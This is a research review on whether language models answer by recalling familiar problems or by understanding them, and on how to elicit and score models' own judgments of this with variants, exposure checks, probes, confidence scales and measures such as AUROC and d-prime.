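| | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
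| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

A model that had memorized only the final answers would fail both new versions. o1-mini did as well on the simple versions as on the originals, so it had at least learned methods. Huang and colleagues argue that models sometimes apply a learned method without checking that it fits, and they call this a new form of memorization. A model could solve many of the simple versions with rules of thumb, without understanding why the rules work. But the hard versions are harder by design, so even a model that understood every original it solved would probably score lower on them.

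*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) avoids this problem by making the variants easier. Its "unpuzzles" are well-known math and logic puzzles changed to make them trivial. Models that did well on the original puzzles tended to fail the trivial ones, and their errors suggested that they had memorized the originals. They failed even when they could solve problems that needed the same logic but were worded differently from the famous puzzle, so the failures are hard to explain as an inability to do the reasoning.

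### Newer models and written reasoning

Written reasoning did not fix the problem in the tests by Yan and colleagues, although it gives a model more opportunity to detect what has changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 27% of the text variants without extended reasoning and 25% with it.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, a model that wrote out its working was less likely to answer an altered school problem with the original problem's answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 60% of them, while GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning, solved 30%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed 3 that GPT-4o solved. But these are two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the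 gap.

*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) finds that reasoning models are clearly better than ordinary ones at variations of simple problems, but their accuracy still fluctuates strongly between versions with the same structure and difficulty. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes how competition problems appear on the page without changing their meaning. Leading models handled these changes well, but reasoning models with publicly available weights had average accuracy drops of up to 55%.

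Reasoning can even make an answer worse. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the newsletter writer chorrocks describes a trace in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer to the car wash question, then treated it as a riddle and recommended walking. This is only one trace, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the altered riddles shows that a model can also do well without extended reasoning.

A label therefore applies only to one model in one mode. The same model may answer a question by surface matching with reasoning turned off and by understanding it with reasoning turned on. Labels for an older model are also weak evidence of how its successor answers.

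### Checking whether the model has seen the question

A model can match a question to familiar text only if it has seen something similar, so evidence that it has seen a question makes recitation more likely. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot because the first 20% often doesn't identify the riddle, and after 60% little remains except a closing question such as "How is that possible?", which anyone who knows riddles could supply. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the original, and counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim.

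All nine models could complete a well-known riddle about an echo, but there were other riddles that none could complete. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the variant. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the variant. We would expect this if models were reciting old solutions, which help on the original but not on a variant that needs a different answer.

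But a model can memorize a text without depending on it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles near-verbatim, yet Gemini solved 86% of the variants and Claude solved 35%. Failing to reproduce a text also doesn't prove that a model never saw it. Qwen3.5 produced close paraphrases of many riddles but reproduced only one of the 30 near-verbatim.

Exposure checks can also disagree with one another. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* applied two of them to the same 513 multiple-choice questions. The first searched the web and flagged a question if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. It flagged 13.8% of the questions. In the second, models had to restore either a wrong option or a word of the question that had been hidden. This check flagged 72.5% of the questions on average.

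The second figure is probably much too high. The study compares it with random guessing, but someone who knows the subject can often work out a missing word, and wrong options tend to resemble the other options. The web search probably gives too low a figure, because a few search results cover only a small part of what models read in training.

The same study reworded 100 questions, and average accuracy across six models fell by 5 points. But GPT-4o improved by 9 points, so some of the changes may be due to chance or to how clear the new wording was. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, which is close to guessing, so there may have been an error in running or grading it.

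A right answer that comes before any working is weak evidence that the model remembered it. In the multilingual study, models answered about a fifth of school math problems correctly in English and some other widely used languages with all the reasoning removed. This early success largely disappeared on competition problems. The researchers attribute much of it to calculation in the hidden states, which is more feasible for short problems than for long ones.

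Researchers can avoid guessing what a model has seen by choosing some of its training data themselves. For *LEAKSCALE*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task offers four values to insert into a piece of code, and the right choice depends on an arbitrary private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh fine-tuned two copies of a model, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest. Each task therefore had answers from one copy that had seen its fact and one that had not. Singh repeated this with two models and two programming languages.

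Copies that hadn't seen the relevant fact scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and language. The gain was 3 to 10 points when Singh reworded the tasks and 3 to 6 points after a deeper restructuring. A model can therefore pass a paraphrase test because of exposure.

Even in this experiment, the label for a single answer is uncertain. In the setting with the largest effect, copies that had seen the fact were right 35.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% for copies that had not. If exposure never turned a right answer into a wrong one, it accounts for a share of the exposed copies' right answers equal to

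$$\frac{35.7 - 25.0}{35.7} \approx 30\%.$$

The other 70% would have been right by luck anyway. The facts in these tasks are also arbitrary, so the model can't reach the answer by understanding. To produce both kinds of answer, researchers would have to plant solutions to problems that the model could also work out.

When a model's training text is public, researchers can look for the likely source of each token. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, did this for OLMo 2, one of the few models with fully searchable training text. At each position they took the 20 most probable tokens and counted how often each one follows the preceding words in the training text. Their score for local memorization is the rank correlation between the two,

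$$\rho\big(P(x_i \mid p),\; f([w; x_i])\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 20,$$

where $P(x_i \mid p)$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_i$ after everything so far, and $f([w; x_i])$ is how often that token follows the last few words, $w$, in the training text. A score near 1 means that the model ranks the candidates almost exactly by how common they are.

In one example, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The "5" had a local score of .81, so a common phrase may have outweighed the count. Two similar scores measure links to the question and to earlier parts of the answer. Li and colleagues found that local memorization was the main influence on up to 67% of wrong tokens. These scores are only correlations. Common continuations are often correct, so a model that had counted properly might have ranked the candidates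 in a similar order.

Researchers can also make a question unrecognizable. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the spelling of words in linguistics olympiad puzzles while keeping the logic of the solution the same. A model can't solve the respelled puzzles by recognizing familiar words, so success on them is good evidence of understanding. Failure, though, might just mean that the new spelling made the puzzle harder to read.

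### Having experts read the working

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had 21 experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry label 300 solutions that three models had written to difficult problems. The experts marked a solution as a "hack" if it replaced the step the problem was meant to test with a shortcut, such as a guess or a numerical search. They marked 35% of the solutions as hacks.

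Some of these shortcuts have little to do with surface matching. One problem asks for six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until the product was right. This bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test, but the answer still depends on the content of the question, because a different 32-digit number would have led the model to different primes.

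Other hacks are closer to surface matching. In chemistry, 60% of them were guesses at the answer, often from memory, which the model then checked only for consistency with the question. In physics, 66% were formulas the model guessed or remembered instead of deriving. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer.

Because experts are slow, Ren and colleagues also built an automatic judge. It found 61% of the solutions the experts had flagged. It flagged 32% of all solutions, nearly as many as the experts, so about a third of its flags must have been on solutions the experts had accepted. When they applied the judge to a wider range of models, it flagged between 8% and 44% of the models' right answers. Those rates may be roughly correct even though many individual labels are wrong.

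The experts' labels have limits too. Only one expert labeled each solution, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree. A written solution also may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the model could have remembered the result and still written a flawless derivation.

### Looking for recall in the hidden states

If the working is unreliable, the hidden states might reveal recall more directly. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report that one direction in these states separates reasoning from recall. One can think of each hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They recorded the state $\mathbf{h}(x)$ at the end of each question $x$, just before the model began to answer. Then they subtracted the average for questions that rely on memory from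 the average for questions that need reasoning:

$$\mathbf{r} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{reasoning}} \mathbf{h}(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{memory}} \mathbf{h}(x).$$

The result is an arrow pointing from one group to the other, and a question's score is its position along that arrow. In Llama 3 8B, these scores had a rank correlation of .84 with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed. The models' answers also improved when their hidden states were moved along the arrow, toward reasoning for reasoning questions and toward memory for the others.

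Hong and colleagues sorted questions by type, which is a problem for labeling individual answers. They counted math word problems as reasoning and trivia questions as memory, however the model answered them. If a model recited the solution to a famous math problem, its answer would still count as reasoning.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how misleading this kind of sorting can be. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in the model Qwen3-14B. Each kind came from a different dataset. At one layer the probe was right every time. The researchers then removed everything they could predict from a question's dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance.

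Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected the format of the task. The drop in its accuracy to chance can't prove this by itself. Each kind of reasoning had its own dataset, so removing information about the dataset would also remove information about the kind of reasoning, whether or not the model represented it. But the experiment does show that a perfect score isn't enough to tell whether the probe detected the kind of reasoning or only the format. In another test, pushing the hidden states from one kind of reasoning toward another had no clearly greater effect than pushing them in random directions.

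Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested the reasoning-recall direction itself on a small model, using 400 questions, with similar lengths in the reasoning and recall groups. The measure was AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen reasoning question scores higher than a randomly chosen recall question. Guessing gives .5. The direction scored 1.00, but a classifier that saw only the words of the questions scored .99. Math problems and trivia are so easy to tell apart by their wording that separating them is weak evidence of how a model answers them.

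The direction also changed with training. Nabi compared the model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. The two versions' directions had an average cosine similarity of .45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A detector built for one version of a model may therefore fail on the next.

A fairer test would use questions with the same format and almost the same words, some of which the model had answered by surface matching and others by understanding. Researchers would first need a separate way to label which answers were which.

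### Why one failed variant is not enough

Matched variants are the best place to start because they directly test whether an answer fits the definition of surface matching. But a model can fail a single variant for other reasons.

One possible cause is a random slip, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues used a problem in which ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. In the original, the task is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version requires the first presenter to sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be in the middle, which is true of a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in half of 20 tries. In 30% of its mistakes, it treated the problem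 as the original. With only one try, the label would have depended largely on luck.

A model may also fail a variant because it is harder than the original. When Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors on hard versions by hand, they estimated that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The rest were ordinary mistakes, such as missed cases or faulty algebra. Even giving the original problem's answer doesn't prove memorization, since someone who had never seen the original table problem could get 1/12 by overlooking the order.

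Finally, the variant may be ambiguous. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of their variants because the open-ended wording allowed several answers. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The rewritten version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A model that gave some other explanation for the first version might have been repeating an old solution or making a reasonable attempt at an ambiguous question.

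Passing a variant isn't conclusive either. A model can guess correctly, or the scoring may accept the old solution, as it did for the cowboy's horse.

### A rule for labeling answers

Repeated sampling reduces the effect of slips, and testing additional versions of each question helps with the other problems. A workable rule would use four versions: the original, a rewording with the same answer, a matched variant, and a disguised version that needs the same reasoning as the variant in an unfamiliar setting. For the table problem, the disguised version could have ten lighthouses around a lake, three of which flash one after another. The model would have to find the probability that each flash after the first comes from a lighthouse next to the previous one.

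The model answers each version ten times, in separate conversations and in the same mode it will later use to judge itself. Researchers also check whether the original was in its training data, for example by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to complete the rest. The thresholds below are a proposal, not an established standard.

| | "Matched" | "Understood" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Right at least 8 times | Right at least 8 times |
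| Rewording | No requirement | Right at least 8 times |
| Matched variant | Old answer at least 8 times | Right at least 8 times |
| Disguised version | Right at least 8 times | Right at least 8 times |
| Exposure check | Positive | Positive |

Every other combination counts as "unclear" and isn't scored. For example, the table problem would be unclear for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a model has a 50% chance of giving the old answer on each try, it will give that answer at least eight times out of ten in only 5.5% of cases.

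The disguised version helps rule out mistakes that have nothing to do with familiarity. If a model also answers 1/12 for the lighthouses, the mistake probably comes from a tendency to overlook the order rather than from the resemblance to a known problem. Tests that ask a model to define a concept and then use it rely on a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar uses. Requiring the model to solve the disguised version does exclude some real matching, such as when a model recites the solution to a puzzle it couldn't solve in any form.

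The exposure requirement applies to understood answers too, because otherwise all the matched questions would be familiar to the model and many of the understood ones would not. The model could then appear able to tell how it had reached its answers just by saying "matched" whenever it recognized a question. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that models can memorize many questions and still answer correctly when the content changes.

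The second kind of evidence can make the flags more accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 right answers are matched, and that a variant flags 80% of the matched answers and 10% of the understood ones. It flags 24 matched answers and 7 understood ones, so 77% of its flags are correct. Suppose also that the exposure check is positive for 60% of matched answers and 30% of understood ones, and that its errors are independent of the variant's. If we keep only the flagged answers that are also positive on the exposure check, about 14 matched answers and 2 understood ones remain, so 87% of the flags are correct.

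Errors in the labels limit how well any judge can appear to do, much as short tests limit the apparent accuracy of readers. If a share $a$ of the "matched" labels and a share $b$ of the "understood" labels are wrong, a model that correctly said "matched" or "understood" for every answer would have an AUROC of only

$$1 - \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

In the invented example that uses only the variant, $a$ is .23 and $b$ is .09, so this perfect judge would score .84. Reducing both to .05 would raise the limit to .95.

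Stricter labels also leave fewer answers to study, and those that remain are the clearest cases. A model may judge unclear cases less accurately, so researchers should report how many they left out.

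## Asking the model for its judgment and scoring it

Once researchers know which of a model's correct answers came from surface matching, they can ask the model to identify them. The reply depends on when they ask, what they ask about and what form the reply must take. Most evidence on these choices comes from studies that asked models whether their answers were correct, so it is only a rough guide to how models would answer questions about matching.

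### Before or after the answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two formats that many later studies build on. In the first, a model answers a question, then sees the question again with its proposed answer and must reply "(A)" if the answer is true or "(B)" if it is false. The researchers record the probability it gives to "(A)", which they call P(True). In the second, the model sees only the question and estimates the probability that it knows the answer, or P(IK), short for "I know".

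The advance estimate needed extra training. For each trivia question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model and trained it to predict the share that were right. Their largest model could separate new trivia questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong, with an AUROC of .864. Without training on either subject, it scored .928 on arithmetic but only .624 on school math problems. When the training also covered arithmetic, programming and reading passages, but still not school math, the school math score rose to .752.

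Judging whether to answer a question and judging an answer already given may be separate abilities. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested both in 20 models. On some questions, the models chose in advance whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. On others, they answered first and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing wrong answers while keeping right ones, yet it answered directly 98.6% of the time when it could have asked for a hint. Across the models, the two abilities had a correlation of only .17, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from −.29 to .57.

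It makes sense to ask a model whether it relied on surface matching after it has answered. Before answering, it can only report whether the question looks familiar, but afterward it can also use its answer and perhaps some working. For much the same reason, Glenberg and Epstein's readers judged themselves more accurately after trying some questions. Asking a second group of copies before they answer is still a useful comparison. If their judgments are just as accurate, the later judgments probably reflect how the question looks rather than how the model answered it.

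### Whether the answer is right or how it came about

Even a perfect P(True) can't distinguish correct answers reached by surface matching from those reached by understanding. The alternative is to ask the model for a process report, a statement of how it reached its answer.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, include a task of this kind in a large set of tests for 18 models. Each problem mixes the conditions needed to solve it with irrelevant ones. The model solves the problem and then lists the conditions it used. If the answer is right, the researchers compare the reported list $R$ with the list $G$ of necessary conditions:

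$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap R|}{|G| + |R|}.$$

If a problem needs four conditions and the model lists three of them plus an irrelevant one, it scores $6/8$, or 0.75. This score can mislead because $G$ contains the conditions a solver should use, which may not be the ones the model used. A model could recite a remembered answer, read the problem properly only when asked for the list, and still get a perfect score. Questions about what would have happened, like those of Karvonen and colleagues, avoid this problem.

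The word "you" can skew the answers to either kind of question. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares questions about how the model would behave with questions about how AI models in general would. In two sets of questions addressed to "you", 72% and 75% of the answers were exactly 0, compared with about half when the question was generic. The paper describes the answers about "you" as statements of policy and the generic ones as estimates of frequency. A model asked "Did you just match this to something familiar?" might likewise say no every time, because a careful assistant is supposed to say no. Its replies would then be no help in telling matched answers from understood ones.

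### What form the reply takes

A token probability is the most detailed reply, since it can take any value between 0 and 1. But not every company lets researchers see these probabilities, and the training that turns a model into an assistant can distort them. Kadavath and colleagues found that such training made their models' probabilities poorly calibrated, but that flattening them all by the same amount largely fixed this on the three tests they tried. With only two options, flattening changes the ratings but not their order, so it can't improve relative accuracy.

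Taking probabilities from the answer itself, instead of from a follow-up question, may reveal little. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took math problems a model had solved and tested which signals were related to how many other models had failed them. The model's average uncertainty about each token had a rank correlation of .14 with this measure of difficulty, compared with .54 for the length of its solution. So even when an answer is right, the model's output can indicate how hard the problem was. Difficulty is not the same as matching, though, because a model may be able to recite the solution to a hard but famous puzzle.

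Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities usually ask it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each of six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, mostly round numbers, and that each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. At that rate, nearly half of all pairs of answers would tie at 100.

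Dai and Wang then varied the confidence scale. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on a scale from 0 to 20, and worst on a scale from 0 to 5. The gains from the 0 to 20 scale over the standard one were modest. On their measure of efficiency, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 improved from .92 to .95 and Llama 4 Maverick from .82 to .89, though this measure has a problem, described below. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread out the models' replies, which stayed near the top.

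A yes or no is even simpler, but a model can give the same reply to everything. In Cacioli's battery, five models kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 instead withdrew 95% of its right answers, according to a corrected analysis in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026). It made only six errors, too few to tell whether its withdrawals were related to being wrong.

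### Replacing ratings with decisions

Models are trained on many people's descriptions of how sure they are, so a model can produce a plausible confidence rating without using any information about itself. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tries to avoid this problem by adapting a method from research on animals, which can't give ratings but can decline a difficult trial. Ackerman gave 17 models science questions and obscure factual questions, recorded their answers, and then had the models play two games.

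In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can tell which questions it knows should pass the others to the teammate, but a model could also do well by passing whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore removed the part of each decision predictable from the question's topic, length, share of unusual characters and similar cues. For some models, he also removed the part predictable from the model's own guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

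Many models still showed some ability, but it was weak. A model's decisions never correlated above .3 with whether it had originally answered correctly. The correlation with its original uncertainty, measured from token probabilities, reached nearly .5 at best. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its teammate well enough to beat the better of the two players, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted models' decisions did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

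Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, these ratings were more closely tied to surface cues than the models' decisions in the Delegate Game were, and less closely tied to their original uncertainty. Decisions in a simpler game, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and passing left the score unchanged, also depended more on how hard a question looked than those in the Delegate Game did. However, OpenAI's models preferred to answer for themselves almost regardless of how good the teammate was, which undermines the game as a test of those models.

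The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the first round, without its earlier answer, and reads "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." To follow the instruction, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models change some answers whenever the prompt changes, so Ackerman ran a control with the message "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If $c$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $c_0$ is the share that change in the control, the score is

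$$\frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game would score 0.5, about the same as the best models.

A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an unlikely option or becoming more erratic, so Ackerman checked for each. A model choosing at random would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong. A model picking unlikely options would not favor its original second choice, and an erratic one would spread its probabilities more widely than before. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all three checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. They weren't the best at the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer is probably a different skill from knowing whether it will be right.

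A similar choice could test for surface matching, which neither game does. After a model answers a question, researchers could offer it a second round, in which they change one detail and ask again. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining the round earns nothing. The model should accept only if it has a better than even chance of answering the changed question correctly.

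### The same conversation or a fresh one

If researchers ask the model to judge its answer in the same conversation, it can see the answer and any working it wrote, which can make the task too easy to be informative. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models (2026)* asked models whether they had produced a word or read it. The models recognized every word they had produced, because it was still in the conversation. For words it had read, one small model was right only 48% of the time in one version of the test.

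Models also tend to trust what they have just said. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by showing the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message and asking how likely it is to be correct. In a fresh conversation, the researchers can attribute the answer to anyone. Kadavath and colleagues note that their models could not distinguish their own text from text supplied by someone else. They also found that showing a model five of its own answers to a question helped it judge any one of them, at least when the answers were short.

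A follow-up in the same conversation can also sound like criticism. *Certainty robustness* (2026) questions models' answers without claiming they are wrong. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 2 right answers and corrected 7 wrong ones, which raised its total from 169 to 174. Another model fell from 133 right answers to 67. A model that drops right answers this easily may also say it used surface matching just because someone asked.

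When questioned in the same conversation, the model may still have information left over from producing the answer, but it may also defend the answer or back down because it is being challenged. A fresh conversation removes that pressure, along with most of the information. It is best to run both, with a neutral message like Ackerman's as a control.

### With or without reasoning

Reasoning before the judgment lets a model consider how it answered. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and that reasoning models give more nuanced confidence estimates. But in Ackerman's Delegate Game, models seemed to do worse with reasoning turned on. Their final answers came with almost no uncertainty, so they had little uncertainty on which to base their decisions.

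For matching, the greater risk is that the model uses the time to solve the problem again. Suppose it recited an answer, then works through the question carefully when asked for its judgment. It finds that the answer is right and that it can explain why, so it reports that it understood, but this describes only the second attempt. Researchers can reduce the risk by turning reasoning off and accepting only a single token or number, although a model can still do some calculation in its hidden states. In a version of the Delegate Game where models output only their decision and gave any answer later, most models tested still showed some ability, but less than before.

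The wordings below put these choices together. The first follows Kadavath and colleagues, and the others are suggestions.

| Type of judgment | Wording |
|---|---|
| Correctness, after the answer | "Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false?" |
| Basis, yes or no | "If a detail that matters had been different, would you still have given this answer?" |
| Basis, as a number | "Imagine 20 versions of this question, each with one detail changed so that the right answer is different. In how many would you still give your original answer? Reply with a number from 0 to 20." |
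| Basis, before the answer | "Do not answer yet. If we changed a detail that matters, would your answer change too?" |
| Costly choice | "We can change one detail and ask you again. You gain a point if you are right and lose one if you are wrong. Enter or decline?" |

### Scoring the replies

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly but fails the paired variants of 40 of them. For simplicity, we count those 40 answers as surface matching and the other 60 as understanding. Researchers then ask the model whether it reached each answer by surface matching, and it says yes for 20.

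| | Matched | Understood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model flagged 12 of the 40 matched answers, a hit rate of 30%. It wrongly flagged 8 of the 60 understood answers, a false-alarm rate of 13.3%. It therefore classified 64 of the 100 answers correctly (12 matched and 52 understood), only four more than a model that never flagged anything would.

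Accuracy is a poor score because it depends heavily on how common matching is. If only 10 of the 100 answers came from matching, a model with the same hit and false-alarm rates would judge 81 of them correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would judge 90 correctly.

AUROC removes this dependence. With ties counting as half, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_m > s_u) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_m = s_u),$$

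where $s_m$ and $s_u$ are how strongly the model suspects a randomly chosen matched answer and a randomly chosen understood one of being matched. There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs to compare. In 12 × 52 = 624 of them, the model flagged the matched answer and not the understood one. In 28 × 8 = 224 it did the opposite. The other 1,552 are ties, because the model either flagged both answers or flagged neither. AUROC is therefore (624 + 776)/2,400, or .58, not far above the .5 expected from guessing.

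Gamma, the rank correlation used in studies of readers, gives a much more flattering result:

$$G = \frac{624 - 224}{624 + 224} = .47.$$

Part of the difference comes from the scale, since guessing gives 0 on gamma and .5 on AUROC. But if we stretch AUROC to run from −1 to +1 as well, it is still only .17, because the two measures treat ties differently. On this scale both have the same numerator, 624 − 224 = 400. Gamma divides it by the 848 pairs that the model put in some order, ignoring the 65% that are tied, while the stretched AUROC divides it by all 2,400 pairs.

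Gamma can therefore be high for a model that is almost useless as a monitor. If the model flagged just one answer, and that answer was matched, gamma would be 1 but AUROC would be .51. Gamma measures only the distinctions the model made, and someone who wants to find the matched answers also needs to know how many it failed to make.

With yes-or-no replies, AUROC has a drawback of its own, which is that it changes with how readily the model flags. The measure d-prime, written $d'$, corrects for this. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. The theory assumes that each answer produces some level of suspicion, that these levels follow one bell curve for matched answers and another for understood ones, and that the model flags everything above a threshold. If the curves are equally wide, the distance between their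 centers is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Here $z(.30) = -0.52$ and $z(.133) = -1.11$, so $d'$ is 0.59. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of answer apart would score 0.

Now suppose the model lowers its threshold and flags 49 answers instead of 20.

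| | Flags 20 | Flags 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 12 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| False alarms | 8 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 61% |
| Gamma | .47 | .43 |
| AUROC | .58 | .61 |
| $d'$ | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Accuracy and gamma fall and AUROC rises, but $d'$ hardly changes, because the model is about as good at telling the answers apart as before. The same theory predicts that this model's AUROC would have been about .66 if it had given a detailed rating instead of a yes or no. This is a good reason to ask for a number or record a token probability.

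The assumption of equally wide curves is only roughly right. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) measured how spread out four models' confidence was for right answers and for wrong ones. On trivia questions, the ratio of the two spreads ranged from .78 to 1.18, where 1 means they are equal.

### Why meta-d-prime does not fit this test

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better when the task is easy. Someone who can clearly see which of two lights is brighter will usually know when they have made a mistake. The measure meta-$d'$ (meta-d-prime) is designed to correct for this effect.

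Meta-$d'$ works for tasks with two alternatives, such as saying which of two lights is brighter. Ordinary $d'$ measures how well a person tells the lights apart. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ an ideal judge would need to show the same link between confidence and correctness as that person. If someone has a $d'$ of 2 and a meta-$d'$ of 1, their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal judge who tells the lights apart half as well. The ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$, here 0.5, is called metacognitive efficiency.

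Cacioli explains why this ratio doesn't work for open-ended questions. A model that names a capital city isn't choosing between two alternatives, so there is no first $d'$ to divide by. Some researchers instead compute both numbers from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ratio then has to be close to 1, and any departure from 1 reflects the unequal spreads, not efficiency. An earlier version of Cacioli's study had this flaw.

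Dai and Wang's formulas for $d'$ and meta-$d'$ also both use confidence and correctness, so the efficiency figures for their 0–20 scale are hard to interpret. Their meta-$d'$ values still reflect how well high confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and these were also highest on the 0–20 scale. For GPT-5.2, they rose from 1.84 to 1.92. The scale is worth trying, but it wouldn't help a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

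Judging whether an answer was matched has the same problem as an open-ended question, so AUROC and $d'$ are the better choices. As another alternative, Cacioli proposes measuring how much knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness. By this measure, the flags in the 100-answer example remove about 3% of the uncertainty about which answers were matched.

### Monitoring benchmarks

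Several benchmarks measure how well models judge their own correctness, which may indicate how well they would judge whether they had answered by surface matching. Cacioli's atlas covers 33 models, which each answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from .498 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, to .806 for Claude Opus 4.6. On average, models were best at judging their answers to applied and professional questions (.750) and worst on formal reasoning (.655) and natural science (.662).

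The form of the question matters so much that results from one benchmark may not carry over to another. Twenty of these models had also taken the keep-or-withdraw test, and their scores there had a rank correlation of .00 with their scores in the atlas. Three Gemma 3 models passed a validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test but did little or no better than guessing in the atlas. The two tests also used different questions, so format may not fully explain the disagreement. But if two ways of asking about correctness can give such different results, a good score on either is weak evidence that a model can recognize when it answered by surface matching.

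A higher AUROC also doesn't always mean better monitoring. Cacioli tested newer models on questions that older ones had answered wrongly with confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions Gemma 3 27B had confidently missed, but was almost as confident as the older model on those it still got wrong, so it had mainly removed errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident mistakes, but its confidence on the rest was about 8 points lower, which is a real gain in monitoring. Similarly, a new model could appear better at spotting matched answers only because it no longer matches on the questions that fooled its predecessor.

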